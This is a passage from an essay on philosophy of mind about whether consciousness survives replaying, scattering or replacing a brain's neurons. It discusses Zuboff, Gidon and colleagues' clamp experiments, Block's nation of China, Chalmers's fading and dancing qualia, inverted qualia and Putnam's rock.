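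Restoring the requirement that neurons be causally connected answers both Spoilars, because neurons can happen to fire at the right moments without acting on one another in the right way. But requiring the neurons to keep their original positions and order would also exclude almost every accidental pattern. Zuboff's ending is therefore a reason to add some further condition, but not a reason to prefer one that permits scrambling over one that forbids it.

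### Replaying a brain's own activity

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, rebuilt the story from laboratory techniques. They start with the working hypothesis that consciousness is caused by neurons firing. A participant presses a button when she sees a green light, while a machine records every neuron in her brain. The experimenters then change her brain in three steps:

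1. They replay the recording with a *voltage clamp*, a device that holds a cell at a chosen voltage by injecting current. Each neuron repeats its recorded activity, whatever signals reach it from other neurons.
2. They use light to block the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The replay continues, and the neurons fire exactly as before.
3. They cut out the visual cortex, first leaving it in place and then moving it away, and replay the recording in both pieces.

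She presses the button each time, because the replay also drives the neurons that move her hand.

Experimenters already do something like this on a very small scale. When researchers replayed a recorded signal in one squid neuron, the next neuron responded almost exactly as it had to the original. But the largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues knew of had 65,536 channels, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or about 1.3 million per channel.

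After each step, readers must decide whether the participant still sees green. If they say no, they give up the working hypothesis, since her neurons are firing as they did when she saw it. Readers who say yes at the first step but no at the second are committed to the view that synapses matter even when they don't affect the firing. Those who say no only when the visual cortex is moved away must explain why distance matters, and whether brain size then affects experience too. Those who always say yes must also accept further cuts, until the neurons are scattered across the world and the brain still has a single experience.

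Gidon and colleagues ask what the main theories of consciousness imply:

| Theory | What it links to consciousness | Does the participant still see green? |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch | Firing of particular neurons | Yes, at every step |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback between areas of cortex | Nothing in the theory says she stops |
| Global workspace | Broadcasting information across the brain | Nothing in the theory says she stops |
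| Higher-order theories | The brain's processing of its own states | Nothing in the theory says she stops |
| Electromagnetic theories | The brain's field | Her experience may change at step 3 |
| Integrated information theory | The ways the parts can affect one another | No, from step 1 |

Two other views are less definite. John Searle holds that consciousness requires the right causal powers of living tissue, so his answer depends on which powers those are. The experimenters' theory concerns how certain neurons combine signals from different parts of the brain, and they say it does not predict whether she is conscious during the replay.

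The answers in the middle three rows of the table depend on how we read the theories. If global broadcasting requires the signal to cause activity in its receivers, the participant loses it at the first step, even though the pattern of firing stays the same. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that integrated information theory explicitly requires a certain causal structure, but whether other theories do is a matter of interpretation. Recurrent processing can be read either way. Functionalists have a particular reason to say no at the first step, because a state's functional role includes its causes and effects. During the replay, the clamp makes each neuron fire, and that firing no longer influences when any other neuron fires.

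Gidon and colleagues doubt that causes should matter so much. They argue that a heart would still pump blood if someone replayed the activity of every muscle cell in it, and they see no obvious reason why the brain should be different. But we judge a heart by whether it moves blood, and the replayed brain meets the corresponding standard because it makes the participant press the button. The comparison does not show whether experience is more like pumping blood or more like a conversation, which requires the speakers to respond to each other.

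Whether an animal feels what its brain replays would matter in practice. If it does, replaying the activity of an animal in agony would be cruel. If it feels nothing, a full replay would act as an anaesthetic while all its neurons kept firing.

The team presents replay as a decisive way to find out whether activity or causation matters. A blog post about the preprint, *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?*, points out that nobody could trust the participant's reports, behaviour or brain scans during the replay, because they would all come from the recording. The blogger thinks that she might be conscious at the first step but not once her synapses are blocked. She could then no longer draw on her memories or form new ones, so she would later seem to herself to have blacked out. That wouldn't prove she had been unconscious, because people can feel pain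 that they later forget. But the first two steps do differ, because while the synapses still work, the replay might change their strength and leave a memory.

The post also reports an informal Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro, in which the recorded experience was 30 seconds of waving at a mirror. Asked whether the person would see themselves waving again, 70 per cent of respondents said yes for a replay with working synapses. This fell to 28 per cent when the synapses were blocked, 24 per cent when the neurons were also spread around the world, and 11 per cent when their order in time was mixed up as well. Blocking the synapses therefore lowered the share by 42 points and adding distance lowered it by only 4, even though the synapses already had no effect on the firing during the replay. The poll measures people's intuitions, not experience, but it suggests that many who find a scattered brain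 incredible are reacting more to the missing connections than to the distance.

### Does it matter where a signal came from?

Blackmon argues that it is hard to say why the connections should matter. He distinguishes the *pattern* of activation (when each neuron fires) from its *spread* (the passing of signals from neuron to neuron). In his version of the story, a master computer, which could be as simple as the cylinder of a music box, fires every neuron at the right moment and receives no signals back.

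If the pattern is enough, this brain could stretch from Mars to Venus. If the computer also runs a spare neuron that fires exactly like one of the others, two collections of neurons have the right pattern. They share all but one neuron, and each should have the experience. The spare neuron might belong to someone else's brain.

Requiring spread avoids these results, but Blackmon thinks it makes consciousness look like magic. Suppose barriers separate the neurons in someone's head while the computer fires them. The computer then removes the barriers and stops its signals at the same instant, so the neurons start triggering one another without a break in their firing. If experience requires spread, the person suddenly becomes conscious, although no neuron has changed its state or behaviour. He compares this to a woman in San Francisco who becomes a widow when her husband dies in New York. Becoming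 a widow doesn't change her body at that moment, so it would be surprising if it changed her experience.

He suggests that the signals between neurons, as well as the neurons, may be part of what has the experience. This partly answers the objection, because removing the barriers would then make a physical difference by letting signals pass between cells. Blackmon goes further and speculates that conscious thought is pure energy, suitably channelled. But this does not follow, since many signals in the brain consist of chemicals that cross from one cell to the next.

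His suggestion could also explain why someone might say yes to the first step of the replay and no to the second. While the synapses work, signals still pass between the neurons, even though the clamp overrides their effect on firing. But that person would then have to explain why a signal's arrival matters if it doesn't change what the neuron does next.

### A replay that does nothing

A follow-up by Gidon, Aru and Larkum, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), simulates a case in which the signals both arrive and have their normal effect. The artificial brain has five neurons and two inputs. Green light turns on both inputs, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one input, and only one neuron fires.

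They recorded the response to green and replayed it with a clamp that measures each neuron's voltage and injects current only to correct a deviation. When they showed the brain red light during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the activity already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current and the neurons drove one another as they would have with the clamp off.

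The clamp still changed what would have happened under red light. The follow-up therefore calls it a "counterfactual eraser" and argues that it creates a paradox for functionalists. A computation includes what a system would do with other inputs. If an experience depends on the computation, switching on a clamp can change the experience even if the clamp then does nothing. In 2022 the team thought that functionalist theories need not rule out experience during a replay, but the follow-up says that functionalists should expect any such replay to alter the experience.

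The idle clamp shows that "causal connection" could mean two things in the argument about Zuboff's cartridges. Someone who rejects the cartridges because the two halves no longer act on each other can accept that the brain with the idle clamp still sees green, since its neurons do act on one another. But if the objection is that the right half would no longer respond to a change in the left half, the idle clamp is just as harmful, since it would cancel any change before it could spread.

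Integrated information theory is an example of the second view. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which depends on how all the possible states of a system lead to one another. A brain whose neurons were all silent could still have a high Φ if they could affect one another. According to the follow-up, the idle clamp sharply reduces Φ, which is consistent with the theory because it concerns what a system is, not what it is currently doing.

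*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) proposes a test that also depends on what would happen under other conditions. An experimenter changes an intermediate state of the system and checks whether the rest responds as the original mechanism would. A recording fails, as the lamps on timers did. The brain with the idle clamp would presumably fail too, because the clamp would undo the change.

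A critic may ask why idle equipment should affect present consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) discusses this objection, which also arises for Tim Maudlin's machine with its unused connections. Anyone who thinks idle equipment does affect consciousness has to accept that switching on the clamp could end the experience of green even though every neuron kept firing for the same reasons as before.

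## Block's nation of China and Chalmers's neuron replacement

Gidon, Aru and Larkum's clamp leaves a brain's neurons in place but removes the response they would have had to red light. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block described the opposite case, a system that would respond to every input as the brain would but is made up of the population of China.

### A billion people with radios

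Block begins with a robot whose hollow head contains a crowd of little men. Nerves from the robot's sense organs switch on lamps inside the head, and buttons there set off the nerves that move its muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. Each man carries out the instruction in one box of a machine table, which Putnam used to describe an organism. For example, when the card reads G and lamp 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

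Block also gives the machine table of a simple vending machine, which sells Coke for a dime (ten cents) and accepts nickels (five cents):

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

Four people could run this machine by taking one box each. When a customer puts in two nickels, one person changes the card to state 2, and another hands over a Coke and changes the card back. The two people in charge of dimes do nothing, but the group matches the table only if those two would have acted had the customer put in a dime. Block says that a mind's organisation at a given moment also depends partly on what it would do with other inputs.

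In the full version, each of a billion Chinese citizens gets a two-way radio and one of the little men's jobs. Satellites display the current state to everyone, and radio connects the population to an artificial body. For an hour, the nation has the machine table of a particular person. If that person would be in pain, Putnam's kind of functionalism implies that the nation is in pain. Block doubts that the nation would feel anything. He named this the absent qualia argument, after the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience, *qualia*.

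Block sees nothing absurd in a person whose brain and body communicate by radio, so distance is not what troubles him. He even imagines businesses that remove customers' brains for cleaning while the customers go about their day.

Block's nation also differs from a scrambled brain, in which every neuron keeps its own role. Each citizen handles one box in a table for the whole brain, so no citizen corresponds to any neuron, and only one citizen acts at each step. Someone could, for that reason, deny that the nation feels pain and still think that a scattered set of neurons does.

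### Is the doubt reasonable?

Block knows that a strange example can mislead us, so he looks for a reason behind the intuition that the nation has no experience. One possible reason is that its parts already have minds of their own. Putnam meant his condition about swarms of bees to exclude such cases. Block challenges this reason by imagining people smaller than electrons who fly spaceships that imitate the particles of our matter. A human colonist eats food grown from this matter until her body consists mostly of spaceships. Block thinks she would still feel pain, because the synapses in her brain would work as they always had.

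Block concludes that the important factor is how the small people contribute to the whole. In the colonist, they change only what her particles are made of, whereas in the nation they replace the brain's biology and perhaps also its psychology. He thinks it reasonable to suspect that experience depends on either the biology or the psychology.

Block admits that a lump of grey tissue looks no more capable of feeling than a crowd does. But each of us has a brain and knows that it comes with experience, whereas we have no such knowledge of the nation. The nation's behaviour isn't evidence of experience either, because if its body screams after an injury, it does so because its designers copied us.

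David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that intuition is a poor guide to what can have experience. It seems just as unlikely that 100 billion neurons would produce experience, and yet they do. Block's point about first-hand knowledge explains why we should believe in the brain's experience despite this intuition, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust the same intuition about the nation.

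Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the nation is far too small. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they argued that a mind would need a number of little people equal to 1 followed by at least 30 million zeros. Numbers this large arise because a machine table needs a column for every state of the whole system. A system with only 100 million parts that are each on or off has 2^100,000,000 states, a number with about 30 million digits. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so an intuition about a billion people may not apply to it. But if each person did the job of one neuron, 86 billion people would be enough, and most people would probably have the same doubt about them.

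Others object to how the argument starts. *Function and Phenomenology* quotes the philosopher David Cole, who wrote in 1994 that anyone who simply supposes a system with the right organisation and no experience has supposed that functionalism is false. Block would deny that he simply supposes it. He rejects a doctrine that has an absurd consequence, unless we have independent reason to believe it or can explain the absurdity away. In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, Shoemaker replies to Block and defends his own view that every functional duplicate has some experience.

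Functionalists can also make their theory stricter. The blog post *China brain* recommends the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's view that a mental state's role belongs to a specific kind of mechanism, not just to a pattern of causes. A nation that exchanges radio messages need not contain that mechanism. Functionalists who adopt this view must then decide whether neurons joined by radio still contain it.

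### Organisational invariance

Chalmers thinks the competing intuitions don't settle the dispute, and he tries to give the independent reason Block asks for. He defends the *principle of organisational invariance*, the principle that if one system is conscious, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experience.

Chalmers defines a functional organisation by its number of parts, the possible states of each part, and how each part's next state depends on the earlier states and on inputs. These are the items in the equation for xᵢ(t + 1) used for the four lamps. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time, since a sleeping twin does not share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

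This list does not include the positions of the parts. So if the principle is true, and moving the parts preserves how they depend on one another, the scrambled person has the same experience as before.

Chalmers limits the principle to what can happen under the actual laws of nature. He grants that a duplicate that feels nothing is conceivable, just like a world in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false. He claims only that no such duplicate could exist in our world. His arguments could not prove more, because they start from the observed fact that people have experiences and rely on judgements about what is plausible.

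The principle also doesn't imply that a silicon duplicate is possible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness needs.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers's first argument starts by supposing that he is wrong:

1. A robot has a silicon chip for every neuron in some person's brain, and has the same organisation as that person, but no experience.
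2. Between the person and the robot there is a series of possible systems, each with one more chip than the last and all with the same organisation.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades.
4. It does not stop suddenly.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle has dim experience but judges it to be vivid.
6. A rational being whose mind is working normally is not so badly wrong about its own experience.
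7. Therefore the robot has experience after all.

Each chip in step 2 has devices that convert incoming electrical signals and chemicals into digital form and convert its output back. When chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the chips can exchange digital signals directly. By the end, none of the processing depends on chemistry.

Step 4 is plausible because if experience stopped suddenly, its presence would depend on a single neuron. An engineer could turn a whole field of experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. The same reasoning applies within the neuron, so a few molecules would make the difference. Chalmers says no known fundamental law has a break like this.

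To illustrate step 5, Chalmers imagines a system called Joe watching a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink but says that the players' shirts are bright red. He complains about the noise, although he hears only a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache that he feels as the slightest twinge. He can't correct himself, because he has the same organisation as someone who sees bright red.

Experience also fades when we fall asleep, but then we stop responding and judging that we are wide awake, while Joe's responses and judgements stay the same. Chalmers considers patients who are blind but insist that they can see. He says their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

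Chalmers's argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, but that puzzle depends on ignoring borderline cases. Chalmers allows for them, and argues that a half-faded Joe is implausible because Joe would be mistaken about his own experience.

John Searle described a different middle case. As the chips take over, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. He is right about his experience but has lost control of what he says. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could hold the new belief that he is going blind. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when he was enjoying the game, and Searle doesn't think that the chips have beliefs. So the belief would have to exist without any corresponding change in how the brain works.

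### Dancing qualia

Fading concerns whether a duplicate has any experience. It doesn't exclude a duplicate who sees blue where the original sees red, because the systems in between could see intermediate colours just as vividly. Chalmers's second argument is about that case:

1. Suppose that a person and a silicon duplicate have the same organisation, but the person sees red where the duplicate sees blue.
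2. Divide the series between them into ten equal steps. At least one step makes a noticeable difference to the colour.
3. Build the circuit that changes at that step, and install it in the brain as a backup, with a switch that selects which of the two circuits affects the rest of the brain.
4. Flipping the switch changes the colour that the person sees.
5. The organisation stays the same, so the person does not notice.
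6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice such a large change.
7. Therefore no such duplicate exists.

Step 2 follows from arithmetic. If the two colours differ by *D* and ten steps lead from one to the other, the largest step must be at least *D*/10. For example, if red and blue are fifty just-noticeable differences apart, some step covers at least five, a difference that should be easy to see.

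With the switch, the engineers could make the experienced colour "dance" back and forth. The person would go on looking at an apple and talking about it without being startled or thinking that anything odd was happening. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes, because the colour changes suddenly while the person is looking at it.

The steps could also be too small to notice. If two shades of red are only nine just-noticeable differences apart, each of ten steps between them could be less than one such difference. Larger steps would help, but a flip that replaced half the brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Chalmers would allow a flip to replace perhaps 20 or 25 per cent of the brain. He adds that colour probably depends on a small part of the brain, so one flip could replace all of that part and leave most of the brain unchanged.

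Chalmers accepts that colours at the edge of someone's attention might change unnoticed. But it would be strange if organisation determined only the experiences we attend to, so that an altered colour changed back whenever we looked at it.

### Moving neurons instead of replacing them

Chalmers mentions that a part's position can change while its role stays the same. We can therefore run both arguments with displaced neurons instead of chips. Suppose surgeons take neurons out of a brain one at a time and keep each alive in its own bath somewhere in the same city. Optical fibres, like the ones that could have replaced Zuboff's wires, join each neuron to its old partners, and a device delays every signal until the moment it would have arrived in the intact brain. If neurons also affect one another through electric fields or chemicals in the fluid, the device reproduces those effects.

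If the fully scattered brain felt nothing, experience would have to either vanish when one particular neuron left the skull or fade while the person went on describing a bright red car. If the scattered brain saw blue instead of red, the surgeons could grow a living copy of the colour circuit, scatter it across the city, and install a switch. The car would look red, then blue, then red again as they switched between the compact and scattered circuits, but the person would notice no change.

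If Chalmers's steps are sound, relocating the cells preserves both the existence and the character of experience. Every cell stays alive, so neither argument here depends on whether silicon can do what cells do.

The conclusion doesn't extend to Zuboff's cartridges. A half-brain that receives recorded signals no longer responds to the other half, so its organisation has changed. As the cartridges took over more of the brain, the person would go on describing the pond but would lose the ability to respond to anything outside the programme. We couldn't then call the person a rational being whose mind was working normally, so step 6 of the fading argument would not apply.

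A brain spread halfway round the Earth can keep its organisation only by running slowly, and nobody can switch a slow circuit into a fast brain. Chalmers suggests slowing down the rest of the system too. The change of speed might itself alter experience, although he sees no reason why it should.

Chalmers also extends the fading argument from neurons to people with radios, who take over the neurons' jobs one by one. These people then take on each other's tasks, keeping written records of each part's state, until one person does everything. Relocation would then become addressing, since the states would be marks on paper that someone looks up. Chalmers thinks the experience would survive if the causal organisation did. Someone who thinks that looked-up connections are less real than wires will deny that the organisation survives.

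Pockett's field theory conflicts with this result because it allows scattering to change experience without changing function. She would have to accept that someone could look straight at a car while the colour they experienced changed, and not notice. Chalmers gives a reason to think this unlikely but doesn't show that it is impossible.

### Could a change go unnoticed?

Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks introspection could miss a real difference in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signal before and after the switch, and he sees nothing absurd in that. A commenter on his blog post replies that Chalmers never called an unnoticed change contradictory, and would grant that it is logically possible.

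A person can notice a change in colour only by comparing the present colour with a memory of the earlier one. If that comparison is a process in the brain, preserving the brain's organisation also preserves the result of the comparison. The person will therefore judge that nothing has changed, whether or not the experience has.

For this reason, carrying out the experiment would tell us nothing. Chalmers predicts that the subject would report a constant red, and says that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But suppose we start out thinking that a change and no change are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the report alters the odds by the factor

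P(report of no change | experience changed) / P(report of no change | experience unchanged) = 1/1

so the odds stay even.

Each argument therefore depends mainly on step 6. Our reason for believing that attentive people notice large changes in their experience is that they normally do. But in every case we know of, the person's brain also began to work differently, which is how the person came to report a change. So we can't infer from those cases what would happen if the experience changed and the brain's organisation did not.

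People who deny that the robot has experience already think that its sincere-sounding reports of experience are false. Joe's reports come from the same organisation, with fewer chips, so it isn't clear why these people should find it so surprising that he is wrong.

Chalmers's best answer is that giving up step 6 would also undermine our confidence that everyday experience is stable. The molecules in our brains and their positions change all the time. If experience could change unnoticed whenever something other than organisation changed, our experience of colour might be switching back and forth now. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology can reply that everyday changes leave the same kind of living mechanism in place. Neurons must shift slightly all the time, so someone who thinks layout matters has more to explain, namely how far a neuron can move before experience changes and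 why it changes at that point.

### Could a replacement be exact?

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. He doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material makes sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, or two processes might fall slightly out of step. He credits the philosopher Rosa Cao with pressing him on the supposed irrelevance of biological detail when he taught the standard view.

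The neuron from the discussion of Zuboff's wires shows how small timing errors could matter. It fires when its input reaches 1, and each signal adds 0.6, which halves every 10 milliseconds. Two signals that arrive together add up to 1.2, so the neuron fires. But suppose one of them passes through 100 chips, each 0.1 milliseconds slow. That signal arrives 10 milliseconds late, when only 0.3 of the other remains, so the total is 0.9 and the neuron does not fire. If the errors were random, as often early as late, they would mostly cancel. The signal would typically be about 1 millisecond early or late, and the neuron would still fire.

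In a later book, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so the same neuron might have fired slightly earlier or later anyway. A duplicate therefore only needs to stay within the range of what the original could have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so small differences build up over time. A chip that stays within the range on one occasion may still cause the brain to develop differently over a year.

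If he is right, the fading argument is unconvincing for any replacement that someone could actually carry out. Experience might fade as the brain's workings and behaviour changed, and then Joe would not have to be wrong about anything. But tiny differences in timing alone are not a reason to expect large differences in experience.

Chalmers had already considered the possibility that no chip could do a neuron's job. In that case, he says, silicon duplicates don't exist, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. The forum post *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* makes a similar objection to simulations, that they match the original only over a limited range of conditions. For example, a model of a fluid may fail at very high temperatures or when the fluid meets certain chemicals.

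Moving neurons avoids part of this problem, because each cell keeps its own chemistry and way of learning, but the links between cells are difficult to reproduce. Block, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, points out that neurons release chemicals that spread slowly through the surrounding fluid, and that some pairs of neurons have direct openings through which many kinds of molecule pass. An optical fibre carries none of these molecules, so the device at each end would have to measure them and supply the same amounts on the other side at the right time.

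### Why living tissue might matter

Even an exact duplicate might lack the causal powers of living tissue that Searle thinks consciousness requires. Several more recent writers have proposed biological features that could matter, and their proposals have different consequences for a scattered brain.

Godfrey-Smith suggests that experience depends on a combination of signals between particular cells and large-scale patterns of electrical activity, such as the rhythms that electrodes on the scalp pick up. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies' brain activity usually followed the larger object. The researchers then paired the smaller object with a reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains. Afterwards, a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second tended to synchronize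 with the smaller object's flicker.

This links the rhythm to attention but does not show that it is part of experience. Block has reasonably asked Godfrey-Smith why modern electric lights, which flicker at many rates and might disturb such rhythms, have no obvious effects on what we experience.

If Godfrey-Smith is right, scattering the brain could affect experience even though every neuron stays alive. The neurons could still keep a common rhythm, because the device preserves their timing. But their electrical activity would no longer combine into a single pattern in one piece of tissue. Whether this changes experience depends on whether experience requires only the common rhythm or also the combined electrical activity.

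Block discussed his 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, on a podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll. He distinguishes roles, which are the causal organisation, from realisers, which carry out the roles. An abacus and an electronic calculator can add the same numbers by different processes. Block suspects that such differences matter to experience, but he doesn't tie experience to a particular material. A neuron built with different ions might do as well if it used a similar mechanism. He considers his view and the opposing one equally plausible, and says he has no strong evidence for his.

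One mechanism Block has proposed is the constant change from electrical to chemical signals and back. Scattering a brain's neurons and connecting them with optical links would interrupt this change at every synapse. But the surgeons could restore it by having the device at each receiving neuron release the usual chemical, so Block's proposal rules out only some ways of scattering a brain.

Block uses freezing to explain why a computation might not be enough for experience. A computer can go through all the steps that describe how water freezes, and nothing in it turns to ice. The online post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers with a simulated calculator, which really does add. Both examples are sound, and Block thinks we don't know which of them experience resembles. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* reports that he also anticipates an argument over whether the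 mechanisms that realise a computation are themselves computational. He answers that anyone who keeps looking at smaller mechanisms eventually reaches one that isn't.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely along current lines, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, a summary of an interview with him, gives the example of neurons that interact with the body's metabolism, which a full simulation of the brain would also have to include.

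It is unclear what this implies for neurons in separate baths. Each cell is alive and has its own metabolism, so if experience depends on living cells, the scattered brain meets that condition. But the attendants keep the cells fed and warm, and the cells no longer belong to a body that has to keep itself alive. If experience depends on an organism that maintains itself, scattering the brain may remove the feature that matters, although an intact brain in a bath would lack it too.

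In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a reply to Seth, Kleiner argues that most of the features Seth describes might not belong only to living things. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026), another reply, grants that a simulated metabolism differs physically from a real one, but points out that this alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. The difference would also have to affect experience, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

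A biological theory can also be consistent with Chalmers's principle. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* proposes that the crucial question is whether the laws of nature allow consciousness without biological states. If they don't, because only living tissue can have the organisation that consciousness needs, then both the biological requirement and the principle would be true. A silicon brain would feel nothing because it couldn't have the right organisation, and the principle would still apply to living neurons scattered across a city.

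### Swapped colours

Scrambling might preserve vivid experience but change its quality, so that a scattered brain would see red things as green. The problem of *inverted qualia* is whether two systems can share all their functional roles and differ only in this way.

Block imagines identical twins, one of whom receives lenses at birth that swap red and green. Both grow up calling tomatoes red. At 21 they are functionally equivalent, and Block takes this as some evidence that each sees red as the other sees green.

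Whether the twins share a functional organisation depends on what we count as the inputs. They do if the inputs are tomatoes and grass, but not if the inputs are signals in the optic nerve, because the signal that leads one twin to say "red" leads the other to say "green". Chalmers mostly describes brains neuron by neuron, and at that level the twins are not duplicates. But he allows that a coarser description might also be enough, provided it determines everything a system is disposed to do. The twins are a problem for any description coarse enough to apply equally to both.

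Some people may see red and green reversed, a possibility that Block, in the interview with Carroll, credits the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin with pointing out. The eye's medium- and long-wave cones, the cells we mainly use to tell red from green, contain different pigments. One genetic variant puts the medium-wave pigment in both types of cone, and another puts the long-wave pigment in both. Either variant alone makes it hard to tell red from green. Someone who inherits both should have the pigments swapped, and would distinguish the two colours about as well as anyone. The suggestion that they would see the colours reversed assumes that the rest of their visual system treats each cone as it would in other people, which nobody can yet test.

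A swap would leave every role unchanged only if the swapped roles mirrored each other exactly. Block's example from physics is the proton and the antiproton. If we describe each only by its relations to other particles, the two descriptions are the same, so we can't tell which particle we have described. The ring of four cells had the same problem, since we could renumber the cells without changing the wiring.

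Human colours don't seem to be as symmetrical as that. Suppose someone rates how different four colours look, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| Green and yellow | 4 |
| Red and yellow | 5 |
| Green and blue | 6 |
| Red and blue | 7 |
| Red and green | 8 |
| Yellow and blue | 9 |

These invented numbers show why a swap is difficult. If red and green changed places in this person's experience, yellow would look closer to the colour of tomatoes than to the colour of grass. If the ratings changed to match, the swap would be detectable, but if the brain's organisation kept the ratings the same, the person would be wrong about which colours looked alike.

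Asymmetry therefore strengthens Chalmers's case. He allowed that people with swapped colours need not be mistaken about anything, which is why he needed the dancing argument. But any swap that doesn't preserve every similarity leads to errors like Joe's, although much milder ones.

Researchers can look for such swaps without relying on colour names. A method called Gromov–Wasserstein alignment takes two tables of differences and searches for the way of pairing up their colours that makes the tables agree best. In a simple version, it chooses the pairing *m* that gives the smallest value of

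Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₘ₍ᵢ₎ₘ₍ⱼ₎)²

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j in the first table, and D′ is the difference between their partners in the second. If two people both gave the ratings above, pairing each colour with itself would be the only one of the 24 possible pairings to give 0. Swapping red and green would give 4, because four of the differences would each be off by 1. If red and green were equally far from yellow, and equally far from blue, the swap would also give 0, and the method could not distinguish it from the correct pairing.

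*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024) applied the method to people's judgements and to those of the language model GPT-4. In one check, the researchers compared people with typical colour vision and people with red–green colour deficiency. When they matched the colours in advance, the two groups' judgements had a fairly high correlation of 0.57, but when the method had to find the matches itself, it paired only 7.53 per cent of the colours correctly. So a structural difference that an ordinary correlation partly hides can prevent a match.

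A successful match would show that two sets of judgements have the same structure and that no other pairing of the colours fits as well, but not that the colours look the same. The study found correspondences between people's judgements and GPT-4's, but few would conclude from this that red looks the same to GPT-4 as it does to us.

The method also could not detect a change in a scrambled person, because their ratings before and after the operation would be identical even if the colours they experienced had swapped.

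## Putnam's rock and the encrypted brain simulation

Gromov–Wasserstein alignment can pair up four colours in only 24 ways, so two tables of differences are unlikely to match perfectly by chance. If a researcher could change the pairing from one comparison to the next, they could make almost any two tables match, and we could learn nothing about either table from the match.

A scrambled brain needs a pairing too, in this case a list of each displaced part's original place. If this list can be as long and arbitrary as we like, the order we find in the brain may come from the list.

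### A rock that runs any program

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each one, like the machine tables in his earlier theory of mind. An object implements the automaton if its physical states follow one another as the rule requires.

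Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing a rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose that it passes through the states s1, s2, s3 and s4 in four minutes, and that we want it to run an automaton in which A leads to B and B leads back to A. We simply call the rock's state "A" whenever it is s1 or s3, and "B" whenever it is s2 or s4. With other labels, the same four minutes become a run of the ring of four cells:

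| Minute | Rock | Two-state automaton | Ring of four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A | Dot in cell 1 |
| 2 | s2 | B | Dot in cell 2 |
| 3 | s3 | A | Dot in cell 3 |
| 4 | s4 | B | Dot in cell 4 |

The method works for an automaton of any size, including one that describes a person in pain. If experience depends only on functional organisation, the rock would be in pain and would have every other experience too. Putnam concluded that functionalism of this kind cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

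Putnam admitted that a rock doesn't have a person's inputs and outputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that anything with the right outward behaviour implements the automaton, whatever happens inside. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

The order in the table's last column comes from whoever filled it in. When we moved the cells of the ring, one list of four new places was enough, however long the dot kept going round. There are 24 possible lists, so choosing one takes less than 5 bits. The rock's table needs a new entry every minute, and each entry takes 2 bits because it picks one of four cells. After a thousand minutes the entries add up to 2,000 bits, and whoever wrote them had to know already what the ring would do.

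### What the rock would have done

Some critics object that "s1 or s3" is not a natural state of a rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could settle whether something has a mind. He objects instead that a system implements a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances.

If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, the rock would have entered some state that is not on the list, and nothing makes that state lead to one we call "B". The automaton may also have states that this run never reaches, such as C and D, where C leads to D and D leads to C. No state of the rock counts as C, so it is false that the rock would go into D if it were in C. The rock matches only a *trace*, the record of a single run. Chalmers points out that a videotape of his life could also go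 through the right sequence of states without thinking.

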